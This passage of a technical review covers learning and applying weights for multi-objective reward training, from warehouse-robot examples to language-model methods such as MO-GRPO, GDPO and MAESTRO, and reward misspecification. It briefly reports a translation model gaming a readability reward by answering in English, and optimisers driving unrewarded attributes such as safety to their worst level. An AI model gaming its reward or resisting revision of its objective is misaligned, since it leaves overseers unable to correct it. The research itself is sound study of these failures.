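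The vase experiments also show that a demonstration defines an objective only loosely. In one experiment the researchers left out the delivery reward and made the judge prefer whichever run broke more vases, yet the robot broke fewer as training went on. Both learned rewards included the demonstrators' habit of avoiding vases, so no positive weighting of the two could reverse it. That habit was desirable, but a learned reward can also include habits that are irrelevant to the objective. If the warehouse's fastest driver always keeps to the left, the learned "throughput" reward may favour keeping left.

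Peschl and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, their method, MORAL, finds the policy whose behaviour is closest, on a weighted average, to that of the demonstrators. Each demonstrator's weight therefore describes how closely to imitate them, which isn't quite the same as how much an objective matters.

The learned rewards can also fail when a policy moves away from the demonstrations. Peschl and colleagues found that performance dropped when they trained a new policy on these rewards. When Adikari and colleagues later tried MORAL on a simulated hopping robot, its results peaked midway through training and then declined steadily.

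### Comparisons under a stated weighting

An engineer can tell which of the two accounts of the warehouse designer is right by asking her to choose between A and C with a different w. If throughput counted for 55 per cent (w = 0.55), the true scores would favour A by 5.95 to 5.80, while the false ones would favour C by 5.98 to 5.55. One reliable answer is therefore enough, provided she can answer as if throughput had that weight.

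*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* applies this idea to neural networks. In each round of questions, the system draws 300 pairs of short clips and 10 weightings, and asks about every pair under every weighting. It then fits a reward model with a separate output for each objective, using the Bradley-Terry model on the weighted sum of the outputs. Finally, it replaces the rewards in its stored experience with the new estimates and continues to train a policy that takes the weighting as an input. One round requires 3,000 answers, which would take a person more than four hours even at five seconds each.

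The researchers used a scripted teacher that calculated every answer from the true rewards, and compared the results with those of the same learning algorithm given the true rewards directly. On two small benchmarks, a treasure hunt and a choice among fruits with six nutrients, the learned rewards did about as well on average over random weightings. On a third, where rewards were rare, the learned rewards gave a lower hypervolume. They did better on average than the true rewards in managing an energy store, and better on both the average and the hypervolume in motorway driving.

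It is surprising that learned rewards could beat the true ones, since the teacher's answers contained no information that the true rewards lacked. The researchers think comparisons guide learning more flexibly. But on the motorway task, the learner with the true rewards got much worse partway through training and recovered slowly, so an unstable baseline may partly explain the result.

The theory assumes a teacher who can compare any two clips under any weighting and never contradicts herself, and the researchers acknowledge that this may not hold in practice. It is strange to ask for these comparisons from the warehouse designer, who needs help because she can't put a number on her own trade-off and would have to judge clips using ten other people's trade-offs.

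It is also unclear what the percentages would mean to her, since a weight depends on the units of the scores. The scripted teacher did not have this problem because it already had the scores that the method is supposed to discover.

The difficulty disappears when all the weight is on one objective, because a question such as "Which run is safer?" requires no exchange rate. The researchers prove that error-free answers to such questions about every pair of policies would identify the whole Pareto front, including a policy like B. But their learning algorithm optimises weighted sums, so it still wouldn't choose B.

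### One objective at a time

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues build on this simpler question. For each pair of runs, they ask a person which is better on each value, such as safety, and which is better overall. These answers would expose the false account of the warehouse designer, because she would say that the policy at (9, 4.1) is safer than B, whereas the false scores rank B as safer.

Their method also handles many people at once. It assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means but differ on its importance. The system learns one shared set of scores and sorts people into clusters, each with its own weighting.

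1. Fit the scores and clusters to an initial collection of comparisons.
2. Train a policy that takes the weighting as an input.
3. Ask a random group of people to compare new runs from this policy.
4. Assign each person to the cluster whose weighting best predicts her overall answers. Adjust the scores and the weights, and return to step 2.

When the system adjusts the scores, it gives priority to the answers about single values. Otherwise it could distort the safety score to fit people's overall preferences, which would bring back the identification problem.

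The researchers tested this on two simulated societies. In one, 15 firefighters balanced professional practice against saving lives at all costs. In the other, 28 car users balanced reaching their destination, safety and comfort. The table compares the method with two others. One learns scores and clusters from a fixed set of comparisons. The other is the stated-weighting method, which the researchers adapted by using evenly spaced weightings as possible clusters. The percentages show how often each method correctly predicted comparisons that weren't used for learning. The last row for each society gives the largest loss under any weighting, compared with a reference set of policies.

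| | Fixed comparisons | Stated weightings | Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters: overall | 91.5% | 92.2% | 96.8% |
| Firefighters: professionalism | 86.0% | 86.3% | 96.7% |
| Firefighters: saving lives | 85.8% | 92.0% | 95.1% |
| Firefighters: largest loss | 46.7 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Car: overall | 77.1% | 89.0% | 90.8% |
| Car: destination | 77.5% | 88.4% | 88.6% |
| Car: safety | 68.2% | 75.0% | 88.3% |
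| Car: comfort | 62.8% | 64.9% | 74.8% |
| Car: largest loss | 18.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The car results show that a method can predict overall answers well without learning the separate scores accurately. The stated-weighting method predicted 89% of overall answers but only 65% of those about comfort. Asking about comfort directly raised the comfort accuracy to 75%, which is still far from reliable.

The firefighter results show that the checks in the previous section can miss a failure. With fixed comparisons, the system predicted 91.5% of unseen overall answers correctly, yet its policies were useless, with a hypervolume of zero. The learned scores worked for runs like those in the data, but optimisation led to other kinds of runs. Predicting held-out answers well is therefore not enough unless some of those answers concern behaviour that the trained system produces.

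Anyone who can judge safety and throughput separately could answer these questions, but there are many of them. Each simulated firefighter supplied 300 answers before policy training began, and each car user supplied 400. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say that real use would require fewer questions during training. Their clusters also simplified the society of car users, using four to six weightings to represent fourteen. Fewer than half of the firefighter clusters led to a policy exactly on the true Pareto front, although most came close.

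The assumption of shared meanings may be harder to satisfy in a warehouse than in medicine, which they give as an example of near-consensus. A driver may judge safety by near misses and a manager by injury claims, in which case a single safety score would misrepresent at least one of them. Asking about safety separately at least reveals the disagreement, because no single score could predict both people's answers well.

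### One objective per person

If a person's total is itself the objective, it does not need to be split into separate scores. Adikari and colleagues learn one reward model for each teacher, from that teacher's comparisons alone. In the warehouse, a dispatcher and a safety officer could each judge the robot's runs by their own priorities. This also lets people judge what they know about. In Adikari and colleagues' example of a robot that handles objects, ordinary operators can see whether it put an object in the right place, but judging its grip or long-term wear takes an expert.

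LEMUR first lets the learner explore without rewards, so that the teachers have varied clips to compare. It then alternates between asking the teachers questions and training six policies, each with a different weighting of the teachers. All six learn from the same stored experience, and the system recalculates the rewards in that experience whenever the models change. The system spreads the weightings over the possible range and shifts them during training to cover the trade-offs better, but it never infers them from anyone's answers. It returns all six policies, and each teacher picks a favourite.

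The robot can run only one policy at a time, so if the dispatcher and the safety officer pick different ones, someone still has to choose. Adikari and colleagues treat which compromise is fair as a normative question that their method doesn't answer. MORAL produces a single compromise, but only because one person's comparisons determine it.

The teachers' priorities also limit which trade-offs the system can learn. In one test, a simulated teacher put 60% of the weight on the first of two underlying rewards and another put 40% on it, so any mixture of their totals puts between 40% and 60% on that reward. With two such teachers in the warehouse, LEMUR would train for a w between 0.4 and 0.6, where D can at best tie with C. A later designer who has a w of 0.2, and so wants D, would have to supply new answers.

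In its default form, LEMUR still uses stated weightings. The system draws them close to the teacher's own, so a teacher whose weight is 0.6 would mostly answer as if it were between 0.5 and 0.7. This is easier than answering for an arbitrary weighting, but the system needs to know the teacher's own weighting beforehand, which the warehouse designer can't provide. Adikari and colleagues also tested a version without this requirement, replacing LEMUR's models with ordinary ones that learn only each teacher's total, so a teacher only has to say which option they prefer. The policies still improved steadily for both teachers, though the results were somewhat lower and more variable.

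In tests on four simulated control tasks, averaging the teachers' rewards or pooling their answers into one model led to almost no progress. LEMUR came closest to matching a learner that had the teachers' true rewards. However, the researchers used the best recent result from any of the six policies as the score for each teacher, while several rivals had only one. Different policies could have scored best for different teachers, so these scores don't establish that any single policy was a good compromise.

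The comparison with the stated-weighting method is fairer because both methods had six policies. LEMUR's hypervolume was clearly higher on one task (3.67 million versus 2.27 million) and about the same on the other three. On a simulated running robot, the researchers also scored single policies by a weighted average that gives the less satisfied teacher twice as much weight as the other. LEMUR's best compromise scored 4,886, compared with 3,313 for the stated-weighting method's best.

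The simulated teachers normally answered 3,900 questions each on the running task, although 260 were enough for adequate policies. Choosing the pairs of clips for which the reward model's predictions were most uncertain helped only slightly. Longer clips helped more, which suggests that an engineer with a fixed number of questions should first make sure each question shows enough behaviour.

LEMUR is the only one of the four methods that its developers tested on human answers, and the researchers gave those answers themselves. One teacher followed a written instruction to prefer fast running, and the other to prefer calm, low-effort movement. Each compared 200 pairs of videos in under half an hour. Training on one teacher's answers alone produced long, bounding strides, and training on the other's produced a low crouch. Adikari and colleagues describe a LEMUR policy trained on both as balanced,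 but they judged this by looking at the gaits. Both teachers knew the method and had been told what to prefer, so the test was easier than the warehouse designer's task.

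## Training a language model on several weighted rewards

A language model has far too many possible behaviours to list in a table, so the designer has to apply the trade-off through training. The objectives are usually qualities of an answer, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Collect comparisons for each objective. People, or another model, say which of two answers is more helpful and, separately, which is less harmful.
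2. Fit one reward model per objective with the Bradley-Terry model. A reward model is a neural network that takes a question and an answer and returns a score.
3. Choose weights and add up the weighted scores.
4. Use reinforcement learning to raise this total, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

The training goal is then

maximise E[ w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … ] − κ × KL(π, π₀),

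where x is a question, y is the answer, r₁ and r₂ are the reward models' scores, π is the model in training and π₀ is the starting model. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of answers have moved, and κ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty makes changes less abrupt than those a weighted sum causes in the warehouse. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(weighted total/κ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose κ is 1 and the model starts out equally likely to give four answers, which score like the robot's four policies. Raising w from 0.53 to 0.55 moved the robot straight from C to A, but raises the model's chance of giving answer A only from 28% to 33%. The model also gives B about 24% of the time, although B never has the highest weighted sum. A smaller κ makes the changes more abrupt again,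 so κ affects the trade-off too.

### Stated and effective weights

Many engineers now use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) for the last step. For each question, the algorithm samples a group of answers and computes each answer's total reward. It then subtracts the group's average from each total and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages that answer.

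Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how closely the advantage follows each reward. If the rewards are independent and the group is large, the correlation between the advantage and a reward is that reward's standard deviation divided by the total's. Suppose helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 3 and harmlessness scores have one of 1, with equal weights. The total then has a standard deviation of √10, or 3.16 (leaving out the common weight), so the correlation is 0.95 for helpfulness and 0.32 for harmlessness. The table shows what happens with other weights and when the two rewards conflict.

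| Weights on helpfulness and harmlessness | Correlation between the two rewards | Advantage's correlation with helpfulness | Advantage's correlation with harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.94 | −0.19 |

When a designer gives harmlessness 70% of the weight, the model still learns more from helpfulness. In the last row, answers with higher advantages tend to be more harmful, even though harmlessness has 50% of the weight.

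This problem arises because a reward model's points, like the robot's safety score, have no natural size, so equal weights on them don't mean equal importance. GRPO still gives the highest advantage to the answer with the highest weighted sum, because dividing every total in a group by the same number doesn't change their order.

### Normalising each reward separately

Ichihara and colleagues' remedy, MO-GRPO, subtracts each reward's average and divides by its standard deviation before adding the results. Two independent rewards then each have a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage, whatever their original spreads. They tested this on translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The language model GPT-4o mini judged the translations against those of the starting model.

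| Llama 3.2 3B | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred to the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

In one example, the GRPO model answered in simple English instead of Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability. When the target language was Chinese, 68.7% of the GRPO model's translations were in the wrong language, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% with MO-GRPO.

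The problem came partly from the weighting and partly from a loophole in the readability scores. When the researchers added a large penalty for answers in the wrong language, GRPO's share of non-Chinese translations fell to 1.2%. The judge then preferred GRPO's translations to those of the starting model 71.5% of the time, close to the 74.0% for MO-GRPO.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, use the same separate normalisation, then normalise again over the whole training batch so that advantages don't grow with the number of rewards. They give another reason for normalising separately, which is that GRPO can assign the same advantages to groups with different rewards. Suppose a group has two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards, and one answer fails both tests. GRPO assigns advantages of about 0.71 and −0.71 whether the other answer passes one test or both. With separate normalisation,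 the advantages are twice as large when the other answer passes both.

In the simplest test of GDPO, a small model learned to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the right format. Across five runs, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the format was right 80.7% and 76.3% of the time, respectively. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, which some engineers do for other reasons, was no substitute for GDPO, because the model then never produced the right format.

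*Decomposer* (2026), which deals with turning symbolic music into programs, describes GDPO as a way to stop high-variance rewards from dominating.

### When halving a weight changes nothing

Liu and colleagues also trained models to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They gave one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within the limit. The table gives results for a model with 7 billion parameters on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition.

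| Training | Correct | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, brevity rewarded only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, brevity rewarded only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

When the two rewards were simply added, both methods made the model less accurate than before training, though GDPO lowered accuracy less. On easier benchmarks, the two methods were often within a percentage point of each other.

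Lowering the weight on brevity from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, a natural way to seek more accuracy, changed the share of AIME answers over the limit by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that writing less is much easier than solving harder problems. In a smaller model they trained, the length reward was already near its maximum after about 100 of 500 training steps. The geometry of weighted sums may also contribute, because the best choice can stay the same over a range of weights, as when the warehouse robot runs C for every w between 0.4 and 0.54.

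They solved this by rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct. Lowering the weight on brevity from 1 to 0.25 then steadily increased the share of long answers, so the weight again controlled length. The new rule is closer to the thresholded priority orders described earlier, because a wrong answer gets no reward however short it is, and it is no longer a weighted sum of the original two rewards. A designer who prefers short wrong answers to long wrong ones would need a different rule.

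### The trade-off that normalisation imposes

Normalising each reward separately removes the influence of arbitrary units, but it introduces a problem with ranges, because each reward is measured against the spread within one group of answers, and that spread differs from question to question.

Suppose a group contains only two answers, with scores like those of C and D. If the designer's w is 0.45, training encourages D even though she prefers C. Similarly, the robot ran D when management withdrew A and B but her rescaled weights stayed the same. Normalisation also makes tiny differences in safety count as much as large differences in helpfulness when all the sampled answers to a harmless question are almost equally safe.

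One of Ichihara and colleagues' tests suggests a way round this. They calculated each reward's average and standard deviation once, from a reference set of translations, and kept them fixed during training. The model didn't exploit the readability score with this version either, although MO-GRPO did slightly better. A fixed scale gives a weight the same meaning for every question, which a designer needs for her w to mean anything. But they found that the statistics differ between data sets and that a poorly matched reference set makes learning unstable.

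MO-GRPO also gives every reward the same weight after normalising. Ichihara and colleagues warn that this can be wrong when one objective matters more, as safety may matter more than style, and leave the choice of weights to future work. In a test where one reward favoured long answers and the other favoured a set length, MO-GRPO hardly changed the model. Ichihara and colleagues call this the best outcome when both rewards are important, but a designer who cared more about one reward would want training to change the model in that reward's favour.

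### Models that take the weights as an input

To avoid retraining whenever the designer changes the reward weights, engineers can train one model for each objective and average the models' parameters in the desired proportions, a method called Rewarded Soups. Alternatively, they can train a single model to follow reward weights given in the prompt.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) takes the second approach with a method called MAESTRO. Each prompt begins with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a description of the objectives and the user's question. During training, the program draws different weights for different questions and scores each answer by the weighted sum of its rewards on the objectives, using the weights in the prompt. In one example, a user asks which animals to hunt for fun. The model lists animals when all the weight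 is on helpfulness, adds advice about laws and licences when the weights are equal, and refuses to answer when all the weight is on harmlessness.

The program also has to choose which weightings to practise. Most earlier methods draw them from a fixed distribution, but Lee and colleagues found that the best distribution depends on the objectives. Of three they tried, the one concentrated on balanced weightings worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness and worst for humour and helpfulness. MAESTRO therefore adjusts the distribution as it goes:

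1. Draw weightings from the current distribution, let the model answer, and score the answers.
2. Shift the distribution towards the weightings that earned the lowest weighted scores.
3. Draw new weightings from the shifted distribution and train the model on them.

They compared the cost of covering eleven weightings of harmlessness and helpfulness, using the same base model with 7 billion parameters.

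| Method | What it trains | Graphics-processor hours |
|---|---|---|
| One model per weighting | Eleven models | 101.9 |
| Rewarded Soups | One model per objective, averaged afterwards | 18.5 |
| Rewards-in-Context | One model, with target scores in the prompt | 20.1 |
| Panacea | One model, with the weights built into its layers | 20.4 |
| MAESTRO | One model, with the weights in the prompt | 9.0 |

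MAESTRO had the highest hypervolume on all three pairs of objectives for which Lee and colleagues report it, and matched or beat the separately trained models. It also beat all three fixed distributions on both pairs used for that comparison. When the researchers rescored the answers with reward models not used in training, MAESTRO stayed ahead, while Rewards-in-Context did much worse than before. This suggests that MAESTRO's lead doesn't come only from fitting the reward models it was trained with.

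A low score doesn't always mean that the model needs more practice, though. In the warehouse, the best weighted sum is 10 when all the weight is on one objective, but only 5.85 at w = 7/13. A method that looks for low scores would keep returning to weights near the middle even after the robot had found the best policies for them. Regret would be a better guide, but calculating it requires knowing the best attainable score for each weighting, which would take the separate training runs that MAESTRO is designed to avoid.

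The percentages in the prompt have the same weakness as other stated weights. MAESTRO adjusts for scale when it chooses weightings, but it trains the model on the raw rewards. "80% harmless" therefore means that 80% of the weight goes to the harmlessness reward, on whatever scale the harmlessness model uses.

### Which objectives need a control

Some objectives don't conflict, so there is no trade-off for a designer to control. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) tested whether an engineer can tell before training which objectives conflict. They paired helpfulness with each of seven other objectives and took two measurements for each pair. The conflict rate is how often the two objectives favour different answers in the training data. The correlation measures whether the starting model's more helpful answers also tend to score higher on the other objective. The researchers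 then trained models with several weightings of each pair and checked whether both scores improved.

| Second objective | Source of the ratings | Correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | People | 0.98 | 3% | All |
| Coherence | People | 0.91 | 7% | All |
| Complexity | People | 0.10 | 20% | Two of five |
| Longer answers | People | −0.16 | 23% | Only 0.9 on helpfulness |
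| Shorter answers | People | 0.16 | 77% | None |
| Honesty | GPT-4 | 0.85 | 18% | None |
| Instruction-following | GPT-4 | 0.88 | 16% | None |
| Truthfulness | GPT-4 | 0.81 | 19% | None |

The measurements predicted the outcome well on the human ratings. One model can do well on both helpfulness and correctness, but a designer has to choose between helpfulness and brevity. The measurements suggested that the objectives were compatible on the GPT-4 ratings, but no model improved both.

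Tsoi and Dönmez trace much of this failure to long, repetitive answers, which averaged about 970 words in some sets. When they generated the answers again with limits on repetition, the average length fell by more than half and both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. The apparent conflict therefore came at least partly from how the models generated text. It could also reflect a tendency of the reward model to score repetitive text lower, and they say an independent evaluator would be needed to settle this.

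Tsoi and Dönmez also tested two ways to reach a new weighting of helpfulness and harmlessness without more training. One uses the model trained at the nearest weight, and the other averages the parameters of the two nearest models. Compared with a model trained directly at the new weight, the nearest model was off by 1.06 points on helpfulness and 2.32 on harmlessness, and the averaged model was off by 1.11 and 1.18. However, averaging was far off at a weight of 0.9 on helpfulness, and each model came from a single training run. They recommend training directly when the exact behaviour at a given weight matters.

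### Asking people about the weights

Putting the weights in the prompt lets somebody set them later, but it doesn't help a person who can't state them. It also leaves open whose weights to use. If users can edit the instruction, someone with a dangerous request can set the weight on harmlessness to zero. Tsoi and Dönmez regard the choice of which trade-offs to expose as a matter of governance. A designer could keep some control by limiting the range of weights users may choose.

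The methods for inferring weights from comparisons also apply to language models, with the reward models supplying the scores. A model like MAESTRO can take the inferred w directly in its prompt. AMPLe, a 2025 method by Oh, Lee and Ok, also infers a user's weights from comparisons, and applies them when the model answers rather than in training.

An engineer has to use the same reward scale to infer w and to train the model. If they infer w from raw reward scores but normalise each reward separately during training, the model will follow a different trade-off from the one the person expressed. No single conversion would correct this, because the rewards' spreads vary between questions.

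The reward models need answers of their own, and asking about every objective for every pair is expensive. In Vu, Nguyen and colleagues' *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), each question is a combination of a pair of answers and one objective, such as "Which of these is more honest?" Their method trains the language model directly on the replies and scores each possible question by

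|q − pₖ| × novelty.

Here q is the probability that the first answer is better, according to the language model's current preferences. A small additional model for objective k estimates pₖ, the probability that a judge of that objective would prefer the first answer. Novelty is high when the reply would change the language model in a direction that earlier replies about the same objective haven't covered.

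Suppose q is 0.6, and the estimates are 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.55 for harmlessness. If novelty is equal, the program asks about helpfulness, because the model seems further from that judge's view. Information gain would instead favour a question whose answer is uncertain. If q and pₖ are both 0.5, the program's score is zero, even though the reply is unpredictable.

In each of six rounds, the method could ask 300 questions about 3,000 pairs of answers. With five objectives, asking about every pair on every objective would have taken 15,000 questions a round. On the data set with two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness, a 9-billion-parameter model reached an average reward of 10.72, compared with 9.37 when questions were chosen at random. Two other methods, which choose pairs but not objectives, did worse than random questioning on this test. With four or five objectives, the method's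 advantage over the next best was small, for example 80.01 against 79.80.

Some engineers remove pairs of replies that the objectives rank differently, treating them as noise. Vu and colleagues found that excluding such pairs lowered the average reward in all nine combinations of model and data set. A model's ranking of such a pair must conflict with at least one objective, so the model can learn from at least one of the two replies.

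The answers to all these questions came from reward models instead of people. The training also gives every objective the same weight, so this method reduces the work of defining the objectives but doesn't collect anyone's judgement of how much each one matters.

### When a model picks the weights

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, want to spare people the question altogether. They argue that users struggle to say how an answer about, say, a sensitive political topic should balance honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness. They train a small network to predict the weights from the prompt. The training data are answers that people preferred to an alternative. For each one, the target weight on objective k is

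exp(rₖ/τ) / ( exp(r₁/τ) + exp(r₂/τ) + … ),

where rₖ is the preferred answer's score on objective k, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour the highest score. The reasoning is that people preferred the answer because it struck a good balance, so its scores should reveal the balance they wanted.

But an answer's scores differ from the weights that led someone to choose it. If the warehouse designer picks C, which scores (4, 8), the formula with τ = 1 gives throughput a weight of only 0.018. A robot that optimised for this weight would run D. It would run C only if τ were above about 9.9, and the engineer can't work out from her choice what τ should be.

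The formula also doesn't use the rejected answer's scores. Suppose the preferred answer scores 2 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness, while the rejected one scores 0 and 3. The person must have chosen based on helpfulness, since the answers are equally harmless. Yet with τ = 1, the formula puts 73% of the weight on harmlessness. Adding a constant to one reward model's scores would also change the weights, although it wouldn't change which answer anyone prefers.

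*Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the weights change during training. A network proposes weights for each prompt, the language model answers, and the program keeps the highest-scoring answers. It trains the language model to produce these answers under the proposed weights. It then adjusts the weight network both towards weights calculated from the answers' scores, as in *Preference Orchestrator*, and towards weights that make the kept answers more likely. Xu and colleagues describe the second adjustment as favouring weights that are "easy" for the current model to use. They report better results than earlier methods on several benchmarks, and argue that fixed weights waste information about the trade-offs the model's answers already make.

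Adjusting the weights to suit the model may well make training steadier, but it also changes the goal. Suppose a robot has learned to run A well and C badly, and the designer wants C. The designer would expect training to correct this, but a method that favours easy weights could instead raise the weight on throughput, so that A became the right answer.

Mistakes are also harder to notice when the weights come from reward scores rather than from the designer, because a high weighted score then shows only that the model did well by a standard nobody chose. If the designer sets the weights, an engineer can measure regret against them, or show her two results and ask which she prefers.

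A designer may want more caution when a prompt asks about medicines than when it asks for a poem, which is a reason to let the weights depend on the prompt. Fixed weights already allow for some of this, because harmlessness scores should vary much more between answers about medicines than between poems. If she still wants different weights, an engineer could train the same kind of network on her own comparisons, so that it predicts weights under which the answer she preferred scores higher than the one she rejected. The predictions would then at least be based on her choices.

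## Finding and limiting the harm from a wrong weighting

Even after careful questioning, the learned weights will usually be slightly wrong. If the designer's trade-off is a weighted sum, we can work out how much the error could cost her. Let w* be her true weights and ŵ the learned ones. Let π* be the best policy under w*, and π̂ the policy that the system runs because it is best under ŵ. Then

regret(π̂) = w* · (V(π*) − V(π̂)) ≤ (w* − ŵ) · (V(π*) − V(π̂)).

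The inequality holds because π̂ scores at least as high as π* under ŵ, so ŵ · (V(π*) − V(π̂)) is zero or negative. Subtracting this term from the regret can't make the result smaller than the regret. The bound is the sum, over all objectives, of the error in each weight times the difference between the two policies on that objective.

Suppose the warehouse designer's true w is 0.5 but the engineer has learned 0.55. The robot then runs A instead of C. C's value vector minus A's is (−6, 7) and the weight errors are (−0.05, 0.05), so the bound on regret is 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65. The actual regret is 0.5, because C scores 6 and A scores 5.5 under the true weights.

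The engineer can use the bound without knowing the true w. No two of the robot's policies differ by more than 9 points on either objective, so an error of 0.05 in w loses at most 0.05 × (9 + 9) = 0.9 points. If training doesn't reach the best policy under ŵ, the shortfall adds to the bound.

Half a point is a small loss only if the designer really thinks that six more points of throughput make up for most of the fall in safety from 8 to 1. Suppose instead that inspectors close any warehouse with a safety score below 4, and that she counts a closure as a loss of 20 points. C is still worth 6 to her, but A is now worth −14.5, so her regret is 20.5. Under any utility function, the regret is at most twice the largest gap between a policy's learned score and its true utility, and an overlooked floor can make that gap very large. The consistency tests described earlier could reveal the floor before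 training, but only if some of the questions include policies on both sides of it.

### Leaving an objective out

Omitting an objective has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. If the engineer forgets safety, the robot runs A, and a designer with a w of 0.5 again loses half a point. The loss is limited because the robot has only four policies to choose from. It can be much greater if the robot keeps finding faster and more dangerous ways to work.

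Suppose the robot can reach any throughput t from zero upwards, but its safety is at most 10 − t²/10, so each extra point of throughput lowers that limit by more than the last. The weighted sum is highest at a throughput of 5w/(1 − w). The table shows the result for a designer whose true w is 0.5.

| Learned w | Throughput | Safety | Value to the designer | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 6.25 | 0 |
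| 0.55 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 6.19 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 11.7 | −3.6 | 4.03 | 2.22 |
| 0.9 | 45 | −192.5 | −73.75 | 80 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit |

An error of 0.05 does less harm here than it did with four policies, because the behaviour changes gradually instead of jumping. Regret still grows without limit as the weight on safety approaches zero. The weights are never wrong by more than 0.5, but the difference between the value vectors has no upper bound.

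Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this result. In their model, a person's utility rises with each of several attributes of the world, but the robot's reward covers only some of them. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources. If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could lower that attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one that earns reward.

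This isn't always bad for the person. If giving up one point of safety always gained one point of throughput, and she valued them equally, she would be no worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore require that, for every level of utility, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that moving too far in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns and rising costs, as in the table, can produce this. When the condition holds, optimisation eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, as long as a missing attribute can fall far enough. Neither a better algorithm nor a different choice of attributes prevents this while the reward stays fixed and incomplete.

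One example of the model is a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The best total is 20, with each attribute at 5. A system that maximises only two of them ends with about 7.1 on each and zero on the others, for a total of 14.1. In the paper's calculations, which start from high diversity and well-being, optimising any two of the attributes eventually leaves total utility lower than at the start. The loss in this example is finite because the square of a negative attribute also counts towards the limit of 100. A real warehouse's losses would be finite too, because safety has a worst possible level, but they could include deaths.

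One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is to prevent the robot from changing anything that the reward leaves out, so that every gain in reward is a real gain. But the robot would then have to leave alone many things that nobody has listed, which they expect to remain difficult.

The other remedy is to let the person revise the reward while the robot works. In the warehouse example above, rewarding throughput alone helps the designer at first, raising her value from 5 to 6.25 as throughput goes from 0 to 5. She should then stop the robot or change its reward. More generally, the person should reward whichever attributes currently give her the most utility for the resources they use, and update the choice of attributes before it goes out of date. The robot must change the world slowly enough for her to react, and must not interfere with her changes. It must also give up an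 attribute missing from the reward only when doing so helps increase the reward efficiently. Without this last condition, the robot might destroy any amount of safety for a tiny gain in throughput, and the best guarantee would come from switching the robot off immediately.

Each remedy guarantees an improvement, but not the best outcome. The person can combine them by rewarding only two attributes at a time, the ones with the most and the least utility per unit of resource, while the robot holds everything else fixed. This converges to her optimum if her utility is concave and the resource constraint is convex, but it requires everything that each remedy requires.

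Another option is to limit how well the system can optimise. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider settings in which random behaviour is harmless but skilled pursuit of an unrelated goal is disastrous. They prove that a sufficiently capable system with a fixed reward for outcomes then performs catastrophically, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what she wants. Her answers to 100 two-way questions supply at most 100 bits, which is plenty for estimating a single w but probably far too little to cover everything else she cares about. In the paper's settings, limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes.

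### Experiments with wrong rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine wrong rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling cars on a motorway, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each wrong reward and scored the results by the true reward.

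| Task | What was wrong with the reward | Type of error | True reward fell in larger networks | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Different measure | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Narrower scope | Yes | Yes |
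| Epidemic | Too small a penalty for harm to health | Misweighting | No | No |
| Epidemic | No penalty for political cost | Missing objective | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting | Different measure | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of total cost | Different measure | Yes | No |

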